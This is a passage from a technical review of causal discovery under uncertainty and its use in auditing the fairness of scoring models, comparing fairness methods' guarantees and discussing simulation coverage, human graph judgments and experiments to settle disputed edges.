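The guarantee also depends on a very low threshold for keeping edges. With 500 records, 100 runs and the recommended setting, two variables are treated as independent only if the perturbed test statistic is within about 0.04 of zero. The cutoff for an ordinary test at the 1% level is 2.576. The low threshold helps keep weak edges but also keeps many false ones, and only about 7% of the runs produced a valid graph.

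Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, get a smaller set of graphs by raising the threshold, which grows with the number of runs M as √(2 ln M / B), where B is a tuning parameter. In large samples, the set contains the true CPDAG with the target probability if B is larger than the number of weak but non-zero partial correlations. Chang and colleagues' set of graphs has a similar guarantee, but they use the set mainly to build intervals for the effect. In Kang and colleagues' simulations with ten variables, the single graph from PC had poor coverage, and the set from Chang and colleagues' method fell short of the target coverage at small sample sizes.

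The trade-off between a small set and weak effects remains. Ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations. B might have to exceed 11,520 to be safe whatever their sizes, and with 1,000 runs the threshold would then fall to about 0.035, as low as before. In practice, Kang and colleagues choose the smallest B that lets some graph fit nearly as well as the best one found. Their practical version therefore relies on there not being too many weak effects.

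Before calculating any effects, an auditor can summarise the set by a lower graph and an upper graph, as Kang and colleagues do. If the set contains the true CPDAG, the true graph has every edge in the lower graph and no edges outside the upper graph. Edges in the upper graph but not the lower one remain uncertain.

Hidden common causes are a bigger obstacle. Chang and colleagues expect their approach to work with FCI, but some of the resulting graphs would not determine the effect. Allowing any value under those graphs would be valid but useless. They suggest using bounds on the effect instead, and leave this to future work. Even when the graph is given, *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) describes it as an open problem to build a confidence set limited to the distributions that a general graph with hidden variables allows.

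### What the fairness methods guarantee

The table compares the methods from the earlier sections with the target. The last row is a general method for causal effects, not a fairness method.

| Method | What it offers if its assumptions hold | Allows for errors in the learned graphs? | Allows for sampling error in the unfairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues' strict selection | no counterfactual unfairness | no | not needed |
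| Zuo and colleagues' penalty | low interventional unfairness | no | no |
| Li, Liu and colleagues' local method | a low worst case over possible causes of A | no | no |
| Chikahara's groups of variables | a low worst case over adjustment sets | no | no |
| Su and colleagues' CF-ICG | a worst-case limit for people with the same profile | no | no |
| Russell and colleagues' list of models | near-fairness under each model | no | no |
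| Valério and colleagues' CF-GU | the middle 95% of results across resamples | partly | partly |
| Rho and colleagues' intervals | the middle 95% of random draws | no | partly |
| Singh and colleagues' CausalGuard | an interval for a weighted average over graphs | no | yes, but not for the true effect |
| Chang and colleagues | an interval for the true effect | yes, in large samples | yes, in large samples |

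None of the fairness methods meets the target. Most take the learned class as given, so they leave out the first step of the recipe. Chikahara acknowledges that there is no guarantee of recovering the true graph over groups if the assumptions fail, but reports that the learned graph still helped make predictions fairer. A method can make predictions fairer without being able to certify how fair they are.

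An auditor could adapt Chang and colleagues' method by treating the sensitive attribute as the cause and the score as the outcome. The auditor should run PC on the features alone and add the score afterwards, because the score is an exact function of the features and including it would violate faithfulness. For example, an applicant's sex, strength and score together determine their education exactly. ε would then be the largest absolute value in the union of intervals. For interventional fairness with admissible attributes, the auditor would have to replace the effect formula with Perković's and recalculate the standard errors.

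Counterfactual fairness would need one more change, because the graph alone may not determine it. The auditor could calculate CF-ICG's bounds for every CPDAG that remains after the perturbed runs, widen them for sampling error, and report the worst bound. The resulting ε would probably be large, since some of CF-ICG's intervals were already wide with just one CPDAG.

### Testing a method without knowing the graph

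Nobody knows the true graph for real data, so researchers need a substitute. Su and colleagues ran PC on each dataset, removed any arrows into the sensitive attribute, and drew one graph at random from the learned class to serve as the truth. This can show how a method handles undecided edges, but not what happens when PC gets the class wrong, because the substitute contains the same mistakes.

Borrowing a graph from an earlier paper helps only if that paper had good evidence for its arrows. Several studies have published graphs for the Adult data that differ on whether sex directly affects income.

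Others ask people to judge the graph. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) learned six graphs of how measures such as accuracy and fairness scores affect each other. Six PhD students looked at random parts of each graph and disagreed with between 1.78% and 10.19% of the edges. Ji and colleagues concluded that the graphs were highly accurate.

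The six graphs had only 14 edges in common, out of an average of 138 per graph. Some of the differences may be real, because the graphs covered three datasets and different sensitive attributes. Still, the students accepted nearly all the edges in graphs that differ this much, which is suspicious. People can usually think of a reason for an edge they are shown, so their approval is weak evidence that the edge is correct.

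Simulations with a known graph are better for checking a certificate, provided that researchers report coverage, the share of datasets in which the true unfairness was at most the reported ε. Fairness papers usually report average unfairness instead. Estimating coverage well takes many datasets. If a method's reported bound holds in all 20 datasets tested, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 datasets without a failure.

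The simulations should also include weak arrows. Su and colleagues sampled all arrow strengths between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, which excludes the weak effects that make fairness hard to certify.

### What an auditor or a court could still use

Proving that a model is unfair can be easier than certifying that it is fair. To prove unfairness, the auditor calculates a lower limit on it for each graph in the set and reports the smallest of these limits. By the same argument as before, the true unfairness is at least that large with probability 1 − δ.

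For example, suppose a back injury lowers an applicant's score by an estimated 10, 6 or 4 points, depending on which of three graphs is true, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. With δ = 5%, the smallest lower limit is about 2 points, so the injury lowers the score by at least about 2 points under every candidate graph. The company could reply that these three graphs are not the only possibilities. If heavy work and exercise both cause injuries, the injury itself may not lower the score at all. A court should therefore ask which graphs the auditor left out, and on what evidence.

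Some findings don't depend on the graph, such as the 3 points that the company's formula subtracts from every woman's score. The total effect of sex on the score doesn't depend on it either, if nothing causes sex and the sample has no selection bias.

When the graph does matter, the auditor can report a result for each candidate graph and name the arrows that decide the verdict. The auditor can find these arrows by comparing the graphs where the model passes with those where it fails. If the company may treat equally strong men and women differently by up to 7 points, its formula fails when education comes first (8 points) and passes when strength comes first (6 points). The verdict depends on that order, so the auditor doesn't need to resolve disagreements about housing costs. The company can also issue a conditional certificate, in which it states the arrow it relies on next to the number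 so that others can challenge the arrow.

An experiment can sometimes settle the question. The company could use a lottery to give some applicants an extra year of vocational training, then measure everyone's strength. If education builds strength, the extra year adds 4 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points among applicants of the same sex. With 50 people of the same sex in each group, a test at the 1% level would detect the effect about 97% of the time.

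Larger experiments could settle more edges. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) learns a graph from experiments that each target one variable, and controls the rate of false findings even with hidden causes and selected samples. The method can determine arrows only among variables that someone has experimented on. An employer can't randomly assign sex, but the undecided arrow in this dispute is between education and strength, and an employer can assign training.
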